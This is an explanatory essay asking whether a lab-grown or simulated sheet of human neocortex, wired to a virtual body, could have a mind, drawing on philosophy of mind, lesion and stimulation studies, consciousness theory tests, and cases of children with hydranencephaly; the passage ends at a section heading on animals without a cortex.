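# Could a grown or simulated neocortex support a mind with artificial inputs and outputs?

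## The thought experiment and the claims inside it

The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it contributes to nearly all of mental life, which has led philosophers and neuroscientists to ask whether it could support a mind without the rest of the brain or a body. Tissue culture and computing have since extended the question to cortex that was never part of anyone's brain, either grown from stem cells or simulated on a computer.

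Nobody seems to have published this as a single worked-out thought experiment, but its parts are in print. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce brains in software, lists as unresolved whether researchers can isolate the brain, or even just the cortex, from the rest of the nervous system and the body. A commentary in Medical Xpress (2019) on organoids, small clusters of tissue grown from stem cells, suggests that an organoid might develop a primitive or even full-blown consciousness, provided it receives input from the outside world and finds ways to interact with it. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, ask whether consciousness could occur in neural tissue with no input or output at all.

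In the thought experiment, a laboratory has a sheet of human neocortex of roughly normal size. The sheet is either tissue that biologists grew, kept supplied with oxygen and glucose by a pump, or a computer simulation. A separate computer runs a virtual room with a virtual body in it. Many times a second, this computer calculates what the body's eyes, ears and skin would register and sends this to the sheet as patterned pulses, at the points where fibres from the rest of the brain would normally arrive. It also reads the activity of the areas that would normally drive muscles and turns it into movements of the virtual limbs. When the virtual head turns, the pulses change to match. A robot in a real room would work equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues describe much the same arrangement as a way of testing brain models, in which sensory inputs drive the model and researchers compare its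 motor outputs with the behaviour of the original animal.

Would a mind be there?

### Four claims

Anyone who answers yes is committed to several things at once:

1. The cortex suffices without the rest of the brain and the body.
2. Cortex that someone manufactured, and that never developed inside an animal, can reach the organisation a mind needs.
3. Artificial inputs and outputs can replace senses and muscles.
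4. A simulation of the tissue does as well as the tissue.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Surgeons might one day keep a healthy adult's cortex alive outside the skull and find that it never leaves something like deep sleep, because nothing is there to wake it. That would make claim 1 false without affecting the others. Or the adult cortex might function well in the apparatus while the grown sheet, with the same cells, never acquires the right wiring. The pulses might be too crude to amount to sight or touch. The grown sheet might also have experiences while its exact software copy has none, even though both steer the virtual body in the same way.

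The argument that the grown sheet has a mind depends on claims 1, 2 and 3. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of claim 1, 80 per cent sure of claim 2 if claim 1 is true, and 80 per cent sure of claim 3 if both are true should be only about 51 per cent sure that the sheet has a mind. The argument for the simulated sheet depends on claims 1, 3 and 4. It also depends on claim 2 if the simulation starts from a generic recipe, but not if the wiring is copied from a scan of an adult's cortex, because that wiring was already organised as the person developed.

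The word "simulation" covers two things. Zanichelli and colleagues use it for a model that matches a brain's outputs by whatever means, and use "emulation" for a model that also reproduces the internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It would write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would most likely make something up. Claim 4 is about emulating the tissue, in their sense of the word.

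### What counts as a mind

In *islands of awareness*, a presentation to a US National Academies committee on organoids and chimeras, Seth defines consciousness as the presence of any subjective experience whatsoever, and separates it from language, thought, intelligence and selfhood. A mind, in the fuller sense, also has perception, memory, thought and goals. Someone lying half awake in bed, aware of the light and the warmth but not thinking about or wanting anything, is conscious but has very little other mental activity.

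In a later paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, and allows that a system could in principle also behave intelligently without having any conscious experience. A sheet of cortex that steered its virtual body around the furniture would therefore show some intelligence, but this wouldn't settle whether it had experiences. Schweizer, in *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds*, distinguishes the mind's processing structure, its conscious experience, and the content of its beliefs and desires. A freshly grown sheet might have the right processing structure but no beliefs, because it would not yet have encountered anything to form beliefs about.

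This affects how much the argument depends on claim 3. It is hard to see how a cortex could develop perception and goals without any inputs or outputs, but bare experience may require less. If tissue can be conscious in complete isolation, the virtual room gives the sheet something to be conscious of, and perhaps a richer mind, but the sheet could have experience without it.

It also matters morally, because suffering requires consciousness and may require little else. A person in pain can cry out and an injured animal limps, but a laboratory stand-in for a brain has no body with which to express pain, as the bioethicist Henry Greely points out in a paper that Discover Magazine discusses. Adding a virtual body helps only to a limited extent, because its face can wince only if an engineer has connected the right activity to the wince. According to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains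 Become Conscious?*, neuroscientists have no agreed way to define or measure consciousness, and ethicists worry that an experiment could produce it before anyone knew to stop. Seth thinks conscious organoids are unlikely, but he notes that laboratories can produce organoids on a large scale but cannot tell from behaviour whether they suffer, and he argues for what he calls "preventative ethics".

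### The cortex and its connections

The subcortex is everything beneath the cortex. The thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, is the cortex's main source of signals. The basal ganglia, a group of structures around the thalamus, help select actions and learn from reward. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord. Cell groups in the brainstem and thalamus make up the arousal systems, whose signals keep the cortex in a waking state. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, helps refine movement, among other things.

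Connecting a computer to the thalamus in place of the senses would be complicated, because the thalamus does more than relay sensory signals. Some thalamic nuclei relay signals from the eyes, ears and skin, but others carry signals from one area of cortex to another, as *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* describes. The thalamus receives far more input from the cortex than from the sense organs, according to *The shape of the human language-ready brain*. Rockland (2021), in *A Closer Look at Corticothalamic "Loops"*, cites work in mice showing that arousal already alters visual signals where fibres from the retina reach the thalamus.

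*A theory of consciousness* describes two prominent loops. One goes from the thalamus to the cortex and back. The other goes from the cortex through the basal ganglia to the thalamus and back to the cortex, and has a particular role in learning, reward and value. Motor output also involves loops like these. *Behavior is movement only but how to interpret it?* explains that only one tract runs directly from the neocortex to the spinal cord, and that it carries commands for finely tuned movement. Two circuits, one through the cerebellum and one through the basal ganglia, constantly refine the motor areas' output, and both return through the thalamus.

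A computer that feeds the sheet a camera signal replaces the eye but not the thalamus. To replace the thalamus too, it would have to respond to the cortex's own signals from moment to moment, and probably imitate the arousal systems and the basal ganglia as well. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones and neuropeptides, signalling molecules that circulate in the brain and body, among the inputs an emulation must receive. The better the computer does all this, the more it resembles an artificial subcortex, and the less a success would show about the cortex alone. Although claims 1 and 3 are separate in principle, keeping them separate in a real apparatus would take some care.

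*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, with 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the whole cerebral cortex, most of which is neocortex. Yet the cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass. BioNumbers' *Distribution of neurons in adult brain* puts the rest of the brain, which includes the basal ganglia, thalamus and most of the brainstem, at 0.8 per cent of all neurons, or roughly 700 million.

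These figures are less certain than their fame suggests. Goriely, in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), points out that the 86 billion figure comes from four male brains. The only other whole-brain study he could find, of five elderly women, reported an average of about 67 billion neurons. For the cortex alone, Pittella, in *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), lists four studies with averages from about 10 to 21 billion.

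The number of neurons in a brain region is a poor guide to its importance. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats the cerebellum, which has four-fifths of the brain's neurons, as largely irrelevant to having a mind. It also notes that people born with a single cerebral hemisphere can function normally, and infers that a person could plausibly get by on a fairly small number of well-chosen neurons. That seems right. But these people still have a thalamus and a brainstem, so their case helps show how much cortex a mind needs, not whether cortex alone is enough. The 0.8 per cent of neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum could still be indispensable.

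### Enabling conditions and constituents

Something can be indispensable as an enabling condition or as a constituent. Floodlights are an enabling condition of a football match held after dark, but daylight would do just as well. The players are constituents because they are part of what the match is.

Most people would say that the mind depends on the blood supply but that the blood supply isn't part of the mind. Pittella notes that a person whose heart stops loses consciousness within about 15 seconds, and that neurons start to die after four to seven minutes. Yet a machine that pumps and oxygenates the blood can take over from the heart, and nobody thinks part of the patient's mind has moved into the machine.

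It is hard to tell whether the arousal systems, the thalamus and the body are part of the mind or only enable it. If the arousal systems only switch the cortex on, a drug or an electrode might replace them, and claim 1 still holds with that replacement added to what the cortex needs. If their activity is part of experience itself, a cortex kept active by stimulants lacks part of the mind. Damage alone cannot settle the question, because consciousness would be lost in both cases. A substitute that works on quite different principles is more informative. If it restores the mind unchanged, the original seems to be only an enabling condition, because a part of the mind could be replaced only by something that played the same role in making up experience.

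### Three general views

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that whether something is a thought or a pain depends on its role in the system, not on what it is made of. In the entry's simplified example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong, a desire for it to stop, anxiety and wincing. On this view, any creature with a state that plays this role is in pain, whatever its chemistry. Computational functionalists also say that the relevant organisation is a computation. Not every functionalist agrees, and Seth lists features of brains that might matter and that a digital computer can only approximate, such as continuous electromagnetic fields and fine-grained timing.

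Functionalists also disagree about how much of the brain's internal processing matters. On the mainstream position, the detailed processing throughout the brain matters. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends an "input-output" position instead, on which the brain's output surface need only depend on its input surface in the right way. These surfaces are the neurons that directly receive signals from the body and send signals to it. He says they would exist without a body, just as a radio's antenna would exist with nothing to receive. An input-output functionalist should therefore have little trouble accepting artificial senses. The isolated cortex is harder to assess on this view, since its inputs and outputs are those of only part of the brain.

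Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living or biological systems that a computer program does not reproduce. Seth holds that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and allows that life need not be carbon-based. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, also counts Ned Block, John Searle and Peter Godfrey-Smith as biological naturalists and objects, fairly, that biological naturalists do not always make clear which biological property they mean or why it matters. Schweizer's related but milder view is that the quality of experience depends on the physical material. A silicon brain running the human program would therefore have experiences unlike ours, especially moods and emotions, which depend heavily on hormones. On that view, the simulated sheet might have a mind, but a different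 one from the tissue's, so claim 4 is neither simply true nor simply false.

The embodiment thesis is that a mind requires a body interacting with a world. *only what is alive can be conscious* quotes the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman as saying "the brain is embodied, and the body is embedded in its environment". This is uncontroversial as a description of people. The thesis is a stronger claim, and "requires" can mean either that the body is an enabling condition for the mind or that it is a constituent of it. Seth also distinguishes theories that require interaction with the world now from those that require only a history of it. An adult's cortex in a vat would have that history, unlike a newly grown sheet of cortex.

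| Claim | Functionalism | Biological naturalism | Embodiment thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cortex suffices | Open: depends on whether the cortex alone has the right organisation | Open: depends on whether living tissue is enough or a whole organism is necessary | No, if the body is a constituent; possibly, if it is an enabling condition |
| 2. Manufactured cortex can reach the needed organisation | Yes in principle | Yes in principle, for living tissue | Only if the tissue develops through interaction, on versions that require a history |
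| 3. Artificial inputs and outputs can replace senses and muscles | Yes, if the signals play the same roles | Usually yes | Yes, if the artificial body does everything the real one did |
| 4. A simulation does as well as the tissue | Yes for computational functionalists; others may refuse | No | Open, but the simulation would need a body and a world too |

A biological naturalist can take the grown sheet seriously and dismiss the simulated one. Someone who cares only about embodiment might consider a simulation with a long history in its virtual room a better candidate than newly connected living tissue. A person can hold more than one of these views, or hold one loosely. Seth ties consciousness to life, but he and his co-authors regard conscious islands of disconnected cortex as a real possibility. He says this possibility challenges theories that require interaction with the world.

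General philosophy helps least with Claim 1. Functionalists and biological naturalists can each accept or reject it, and even an embodiment theorist has to say what the body contributes. The answer depends on what the cortex and the structures beneath it each do, which is a question for anatomy and clinical research.

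## Why the cortex is taken to be the seat of the mind

The main reason for thinking that experience depends on the cortex in particular is that people who lose a small piece of it often lose one kind of experience and keep the rest. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) review many such cases in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back...?* Damage to the right fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain, leaves a person unable to recognise faces. Damage to another region near the back of the brain takes away the experience of colour, and in severe cases the patient may not realise they have lost it. Other patients cannot identify objects, or can see only one object at a time. Damage just behind the groove that separates the frontal and parietal lobes removes sensations of touch.

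Electrical stimulation provides further evidence that the cortex is the seat of the mind. Surgeons sometimes operate on the brain while the patient is awake and ask what the patient notices when they pass a small current through the cortex. Current in the early visual areas makes patients see flashes of light, and current in the touch area makes them feel sensations on the skin. Stimulation also helps to distinguish the areas a perception depends on from those that merely become active during it. A picture of a face activates large regions in both hemispheres, but Boly and colleagues report that current disrupts face perception only when it is applied to the right fusiform face area.

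Small injuries deeper in the brain, by contrast, can abolish consciousness, according to the neuroscientist Koch. In *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, he says that damage no bigger than a sugar cube is enough if it hits the intralaminar nuclei on both sides of the thalamus, and that the loss is most likely permanent. He describes these nuclei and the arousal systems of the brainstem as enabling factors, and says the cortex, along with closely connected structures such as the amygdala, determines what a person experiences.

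Dreams fit this division of labour. Dreaming of a face depends on the same cortical areas as seeing one, so Boly and colleagues treat the pathways from the eyes as a trigger for experience, not part of it. Similarly, they hold that people need motor pathways to report an experience but not to have one. This supports claim 3 because an engineer can probably replace a trigger, but the evidence from dreams comes from people whose cortex had already spent years connected to eyes.

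Very wide damage to the cortex seems to remove experience entirely. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but show no purposeful behaviour. Some have a working brainstem beneath a badly damaged cortex. Koch describes Terri Schiavo, an American woman who spent 15 years in this state and whose autopsy showed that her cortex had shrunk by half. Such cases are limited evidence, because the injuries often include the thalamus and doctors infer the absence of experience largely from behaviour. Koch says that about a quarter of behaviourally unresponsive patients are covertly conscious. When one woman who could not respond at the bedside heard her mother's voice asking her to imagine playing tennis, her brain showed the activity of someone doing so.

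### People without a cerebellum

The number of neurons in the cortex doesn't alone explain its importance to the mind. The cerebellum has four times as many, yet people born without one can still have minds.

*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness, nausea and an unsteady walk that she had had for more than 20 years. Scans showed no cerebellar tissue. She had first stood unaided at four and walked at seven, and had never run or jumped. Nobody could understand her speech until she was six, and she did not go to school. She was married and had a daughter when doctors discovered that she had no cerebellum. They judged her mental impairment mild and her movement problems moderate.

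Nobody doubts that she was conscious. The effects of having little or no cerebellum vary among other people. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a woman of 26 with mild cognitive impairment and a man of 61 with severe impairment. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man whose severe delays in childhood and adolescence improved over the years. Wu, Yao and colleagues studied a patient who could not learn certain movements by association and who misjudged time (*Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*). So a person can evidently have a mind without a cerebellum, but it goes a little too far to call the cerebellum irrelevant to the mind.

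Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, treat the contrast between the cortex and the cerebellum as something any theory of consciousness has to explain, since the cerebellum appears to be just as complicated. The usual explanation is that the cerebellum consists largely of small circuits that work side by side and exchange few signals, whereas cortical areas signal to one another constantly. If that is right, a laboratory could leave out the cerebellum, though the virtual body would be somewhat clumsy. But growing the right number of cortical neurons would not be enough unless they connected in roughly the normal way.

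### Feedback and blindsight

Vision gives a more detailed argument, because researchers can follow a signal through the brain and compare its progress with what people say they see. Signals from the eye pass through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Activity then spreads forwards through higher visual areas, which can respond to a face or a natural scene within about 140 milliseconds. According to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, this first pass appears to be unconscious. People report seeing something only once feedback starts circulating within the cortex.

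In one experiment, researchers trained monkeys to signal whether they had seen a figure against a patterned background. The early response in V1 was the same whether or not the monkey saw the figure. A later response, which the researchers attributed to feedback, was weaker when the monkey missed the figure. Light anaesthesia eliminated the later response and left the early one.

The experiments suggest that seeing happens when cortical areas signal back and forth. That would explain why a signal can enter the cortex and travel far through it without being noticed. But the experiments depend on reports, or on a monkey's equivalent, and someone could have a fleeting experience that never becomes reportable. Some of the feedback may also pass through the thalamus. Either way, the sheet in the thought experiment would need long-range connections in both directions. A patchwork of separately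 grown pieces, each passing signals only to the next, would lack the feedback.

People with blindsight can use visual information that they don't report seeing. After damage to V1, they may insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do better than chance when an experimenter makes them guess about something shown there. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2000) discusses the related case of a patient known as D.F., who could not tell by looking whether a slot was vertical but had no trouble posting an envelope through it.

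Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT, uses such cases to argue that responding to something doesn't require being conscious of it. He told Scientific American that even an experience as dull as seeing a dim light would need something like a cortex. On his view, the behaviour of an animal without a cortex, or of a child born without most of one, is poor evidence of experience.

The first part of this argument is sound. Blindsight is not enough to support the second, because blindsight patients still have nearly all of their cortex. In D.F.'s case, the usual explanation is that damage had disabled one stream of cortical processing while another still guided her hand. These patients show that a lot of brain activity, including activity in the cortex, can be unconscious, but not that the subcortex can never support an experience by itself.

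Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist who thinks the subcortex can support consciousness without the cortex, objects to starting from vision. Seeing can happen unconsciously, but he takes feelings to be conscious by nature, and he traces them to the subcortex. Michel has said he would be impressed if someone who had lost the sensation of pain through damage to the cortex regained it when researchers stimulated the subcortex. A technique that focuses ultrasound deep inside the brain may make such experiments possible.

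### One circuit, repeated

Another line of thought starts from how similar the areas of the cortex look. Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function* (1978) that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit, a narrow column of roughly a hundred neurons running through the layers. In his view, each column does the same kind of processing on whatever reaches it, so visual cortex is visual because signals from the eyes arrive there, and motor cortex is motor because its output goes towards the muscles.

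Experiments that redirect signals from the eyes into the hearing areas of young animals support the proposal, but the uniformity is only approximate. V1 in monkeys and humans has far more neurons under each square millimetre than other areas. The adult motor cortex has almost no fourth layer, the layer where most signals from the thalamus arrive in other areas. These differences may be variations on a single circuit, or they may matter a good deal to what each area can do.

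Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before turning to neuroscience, built a theory of intelligence on Mountcastle's idea. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he argues that the common operation is to store patterns and use them to predict what comes next. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he proposes that each column learns its own models of objects by tracking where its input comes from as the sensor moves. Thousands of columns then combine their results to identify the object, much as several people touching different parts of a cup might agree on what it is.

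Hawkins holds that the neocortex produces intelligence, and that engineers could build a machine on the same principle without reproducing the rest of the animal. Its senses could be radar, sonar or weather stations spread across a continent. He attributes the desire for food, the fear of death and the pursuit of status to what he calls the old brain, roughly the subcortex, so he thinks the machine would lack these drives unless somebody designed it to have them.

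This is close to the thought experiment, but Hawkins doesn't claim that the cortex is enough on its own. He compares the neocortex to a map, which can show how to reach a place but provides no motive for going there. His machine therefore needs goals from elsewhere, a way to move its sensors, even if only through a virtual world, and something to do the old brain's more basic jobs. He also says in *On Intelligence* that a human mind requires the old brain's emotional systems and a human body as well as a cortex. Adding these parts would give the cortex an artificial subcortex.

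In *On Intelligence*, Hawkins describes consciousness as simply what it is like to have a cortex, and in *A Thousand Brains* he expects machines that work on the brain's principles to be conscious. That may be true, but his theory of cortical columns does not establish it. If the theory is correct, it explains how the cortex recognises a cup, but someone could accept all of it and still doubt that a machine built on it would feel anything.

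Koch (2018), in *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, distinguishes intelligence from experience, as Seth does. He describes floating in a dark, silent tank of warm salt water until he had no thoughts and no sense of his body or of time, although he was still conscious. He also cites clinical evidence that the areas responsible for planning and insight lie towards the front of the cortex, and those responsible for experience towards the back.

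Mountcastle's proposal does affect claim 2. If cortex is generic, biologists could grow one kind of tissue and let its inputs shape it, instead of reproducing dozens of specialised areas by hand. The tissue's development would then depend heavily on the quality of the artificial signals, so if claim 3 failed, claim 2 could fail too.

### How much cortex

If Koch is right about the front and the back of the cortex, a laboratory interested only in bare experience might build much less than the whole cortex. The dispute is mostly about the prefrontal cortex, the large part of the frontal lobes in front of the motor areas.

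People can lose much of their frontal cortex. Boly and colleagues cite a man known as Patient A, whose surgeon removed most of both frontal lobes. He later toured a neurological institute in a group of five that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything odd about him. Another patient's IQ rose after surgeons removed nearly all of his prefrontal cortex to treat epilepsy. Electrical stimulation of the frontal cortex seldom produces a definite experience, although it has occasionally produced intrusive thoughts or a will to persevere.

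Sleep studies also provide evidence. When researchers wake people and ask whether they were dreaming, the most reliable difference between the dreaming and dreamless brain is in a region towards the back, which supporters of its role in consciousness call the posterior hot zone. No comparable group of patients has lost this whole region on both sides and kept the rest. The closest evidence comes from head injuries. Among patients still in a vegetative state a year after injury, 98 per cent had damage to the rear part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres.

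Odegaard, Knight and Lau (2017), in *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?*, reply that prefrontal damage does affect conscious perception, and that insensitive methods can miss the effect. They also argue that prefrontal activity carries information about what people perceive, even when they don't have to report it. Boly and colleagues accept that frontal damage slightly raises the threshold for seeing very brief images, but attribute this to an indirect influence on the areas responsible for seeing. Patient A kept some frontal cortex, including part of the motor region and Broca's area, which is important for speech. His case is good evidence that a person can be conscious without most of the prefrontal cortex, but weaker evidence that the front of the cortex contributes nothing to consciousness.

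*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a consortium's large test of two theories that disagree about which parts of the cortex matter most for consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory says that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely by a network in which the prefrontal cortex is especially important. Integrated information theory, which concerns how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, places consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on which results would count against each. The consortium then showed 256 people clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It recorded blood flow in one group, magnetic fields outside the head in another,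 and electrical activity from electrodes inside the skull in a third.

A computer could tell faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain. With prefrontal electrodes, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and only briefly. It could also tell which way a face was pointing from the electrodes at the back. Prefrontal electrodes and brain scans showed no detectable information about this, and the magnetic recordings gave a result barely above chance, which might have come from signals leaking in from elsewhere in the brain. People plainly saw which way the faces pointed, so the prefrontal cortex may not broadcast everything that a person sees.

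Workspace theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. Integrated information theory also failed a test. It predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image lasted, and they didn't, although the researchers had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

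This evidence doesn't show that a builder could safely leave out the front of the cortex. Ferrante and colleagues found where information about an image was present in people whose whole brains were working, and they say they were testing theories, not looking for the seat of consciousness. The surgical cases are more relevant. They make it fairly likely that if a complete sheet could have experiences, a sheet without most of its prefrontal cortex could too. The reduced sheet would probably plan badly and have trouble pursuing goals, so the whole cortex is the better choice for anyone hoping to build a mind in the fuller sense.

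### What a neural correlate is

Even an exact map of the areas behind each experience would leave claim 1 undecided. It would list neural correlates, and a neural correlate only has to be sufficient for an experience under certain conditions. Chalmers defines it as a minimal neural system whose state is sufficient, "under conditions C", for the corresponding state of consciousness.

He arrives at this by elimination. A correlate does not have to be necessary for its experience, because two different systems might each be able to produce pain. Sufficiency alone is too weak a requirement, since the state of the whole brain is sufficient for any experience the person is having. So he asks for the smallest sufficient system, one with no part that is sufficient by itself. He also has to specify the conditions C under which it is sufficient. Hardly anyone thinks that a piece of visual cortex in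 a jar would see a face if put into the right state, so C is roughly the conditions of a normally functioning brain. These allow for strange inputs and a little electrical stimulation, but not for cutting the brain up.

Chalmers calls the small system a core correlate. A total correlate also includes everything else that the experience physically requires. Consciousness researchers mostly look for core correlates, but claim 1 is that the cortex, suitably supplied and driven, contains a total correlate.

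One of his examples shows the gap. If an experimenter shows horizontal stripes to one eye and vertical stripes to the other, people usually see one set and then the other, although the images stay the same. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to press bars to indicate which they saw. Most cells in V1 kept responding to the images regardless of what the monkey reported. In the inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, nearly all the relevant cells changed their responses when the monkey's report changed. So the inferior temporal cortex, or something beyond it, seems to determine whether one sees horizontal or vertical stripes.

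The monkey was awake throughout, with its arousal systems running. Here is a simplified version of the possibilities, with "pattern" standing for the relevant cortical activity:

| Arousal systems | Cortical pattern | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Horizontal | Horizontal stripes |
| Working | Vertical | Vertical stripes |
| Not working | Neither | None |
| Removed | Horizontal, produced artificially | Unknown |

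A theorist could hold that the cortical pattern alone makes up the experience, or that the pattern and the arousal activity make it up together. Both views can explain the first three rows. They disagree only about the fourth, which is the situation of an isolated sheet. Experiments that compare the first two rows cannot settle the disagreement, because they cannot show whether something that stays constant is an essential part of the experience or only supports it, as the supply of glucose does.

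Boly and colleagues place the arousal systems among the "background conditions", along with blood flow, because they influence how conscious someone is without determining the specific contents of experience. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but it doesn't show that the arousal systems only enable experience. The general feeling of being awake, or a pervasive mood, might be part of experience without distinguishing one content from another, just as a bagpipe's drone is part of the music whichever tune is played.

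Subcortical activity does not always stay constant either. In monkeys, cells in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the visual cortex, also follow what the animal reports seeing. Chalmers suggests that the correlate of being conscious at all may involve the thalamus, while the correlates of particular contents lie in the cortex. In 2000, when he was writing, this was the closest the field had to a consensus. If he is right, the lesion evidence has located only the correlates of particular contents, and the cortical sheet would also need the correlate of being conscious at all.

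Some evidence favours the simpler view. Boly and colleagues report that people woken from non-REM sleep say they had been dreaming in about 60 per cent of cases, although most of the arousal systems are much less active during that sleep. So experience does not need the full waking level of arousal. But the thalamus and brainstem are still partly active in a sleeping brain.

Chalmers also warns that lesion studies are a risky way to find correlates, because an injury can change how the rest of the brain works. A system that supports an experience in a healthy brain may stop doing so once a surgeon disconnects it. The warning matters less for claim 1, which is about a disconnected cortex. The most direct evidence would come from brains in which disease or surgery has left a subcortex with little cortex above it, or living cortex with no working connection to what lies below.

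## Children born without most of their cortex

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most or all of its cerebral hemispheres, and a sac of fluid fills the space. The skull usually looks normal, and the thalamus, basal ganglia, brainstem and cerebellum usually survive. The most likely cause is a blockage of the internal carotid arteries, which supply much of the hemispheres with blood, probably in the second trimester. Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014), in *Hydranencephaly*, estimate that it occurs in about 1 in 5,000 continuing pregnancies, but say an accurate figure is hard to obtain because doctors confuse it with other conditions, such as severe hydrocephalus, in which fluid squeezes a cortex that is still there.

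Most affected fetuses die before birth. Babies born alive can suck, swallow and move their limbs, and sometimes nobody notices anything wrong for months. Seizures and stiff limbs usually follow. According to *Unveiling what is absent within*, a case report for anaesthetists, most of these babies die within weeks or months of birth, but survival past the age of five is becoming more common.

Doctors routinely class these children as vegetative. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) describes a 32-year-old woman with this diagnosis who groaned and looked joyful when she heard music. According to her case report, there could be no consciousness without the cerebral hemispheres, so her behaviour could not count as evidence of it. In 1999, Shewmon and colleagues described four children whose neurologists had been certain that they were permanently vegetative,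 but whose carers had bonded with them and given them a fairly normal upbringing. The children played with toys, preferred some kinds of music to others and were anxious around strangers. Shewmon and colleagues warned that a vegetative prognosis can be self-fulfilling, because a child whom everyone thinks unconscious may get too little stimulation to develop.

### A week with five families

The best-known observations come from *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), by the Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. He joined an internet group for parents and carers of children with hydranencephaly, read more than 26,000 of their messages and kept about 1,200 informative ones. In October 2004 he spent a week at Disney World with five of the families and filmed four hours of the children's behaviour. The children were between ten months and five years old.

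The children smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and cried or arched their backs when they weren't. A familiar adult could play a game that gradually took a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. The children responded differently to people they knew, and preferred particular toys, tunes or videos. Some took the initiative, within the limits of their disabilities, by kicking at trinkets hanging from a frame to make a noise or working a toy with a switch, and looked pleased with the result.

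In a survey of more than 100 carers, which Coppola cites, the child recognised family members in 91 per cent of cases, but in 91 per cent the child's behaviour did not show where a pain was.

Merker puts particular weight on absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly for a few seconds and then carries on as before. The children have these too, and parents notice them easily and make remarks such as "she is off talking with the angels". He takes this as evidence that the children are conscious the rest of the time. But a seizure would look much the same to a parent if the responses it interrupted were entirely unconscious.

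Merker observed five families who could manage a trip to a theme park, which is not a random sample, and he had no comparison group. This matters less than it would in most research, because a single conscious child without a cortex would show that the cortex isn't necessary for consciousness. The more serious doubts are whether these children really lack a cortex and whether their behaviour shows that they feel anything.

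### What is left of the cortex

The cortex is seldom completely missing in these children. Of 22 patients in a review that Pavone and colleagues cite, 19 still had some occipital cortex, at the back of the head, and 12 had some frontal cortex. Someone who thinks experience requires a cortex can therefore argue that whatever experience the children have comes from the cortex that remains.

Merker replies that the surviving tissue may not function. Under the microscope it is often scarred or malformed, and it may have no working connection to the thalamus. He also points out that the children's abilities don't match the tissue they keep. They often have some visual cortex but see poorly, and they generally hear well even though auditory cortex rarely survives. The intact auditory pathways in the brainstem would explain the hearing.

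This argument is persuasive about hearing but weaker about vision, because Merker also says that the damage often affects the optic nerve, and a child with a damaged optic nerve would see poorly even if the visual cortex worked. The argument also doesn't rule out that the frontal remnants contribute to feeling. Pavone and colleagues think that some of the children's seizures may start in the surviving rim of cortex, so this tissue may sometimes be active, though a patch of cortex can cause a seizure without doing anything useful.

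Cases with no cortex at all would avoid the dispute. In 1926 the neurologist Gamper described a girl who smiled in a recognisably human way. A detailed autopsy found no neural tissue above the thalamus, which was itself not functional. Her case is good evidence that the brainstem can produce a smile, but a smile could be a reflex.

Pavone and colleagues describe a three-year-old girl in Catania, Sicily, whose scan showed no cerebral hemispheres. They report severe developmental delay, epilepsy and a nearly flat recording of brain waves, but do not mention her emotions. Coppola contacted the clinicians, who told him that she recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried and played with some degree of intention. One said that she "definitely felt emotions". A proper published study of her behaviour would be very valuable, but these are clinicians' private recollections, and a scan is less thorough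 than Gamper's examination.

### Animals without a cortex

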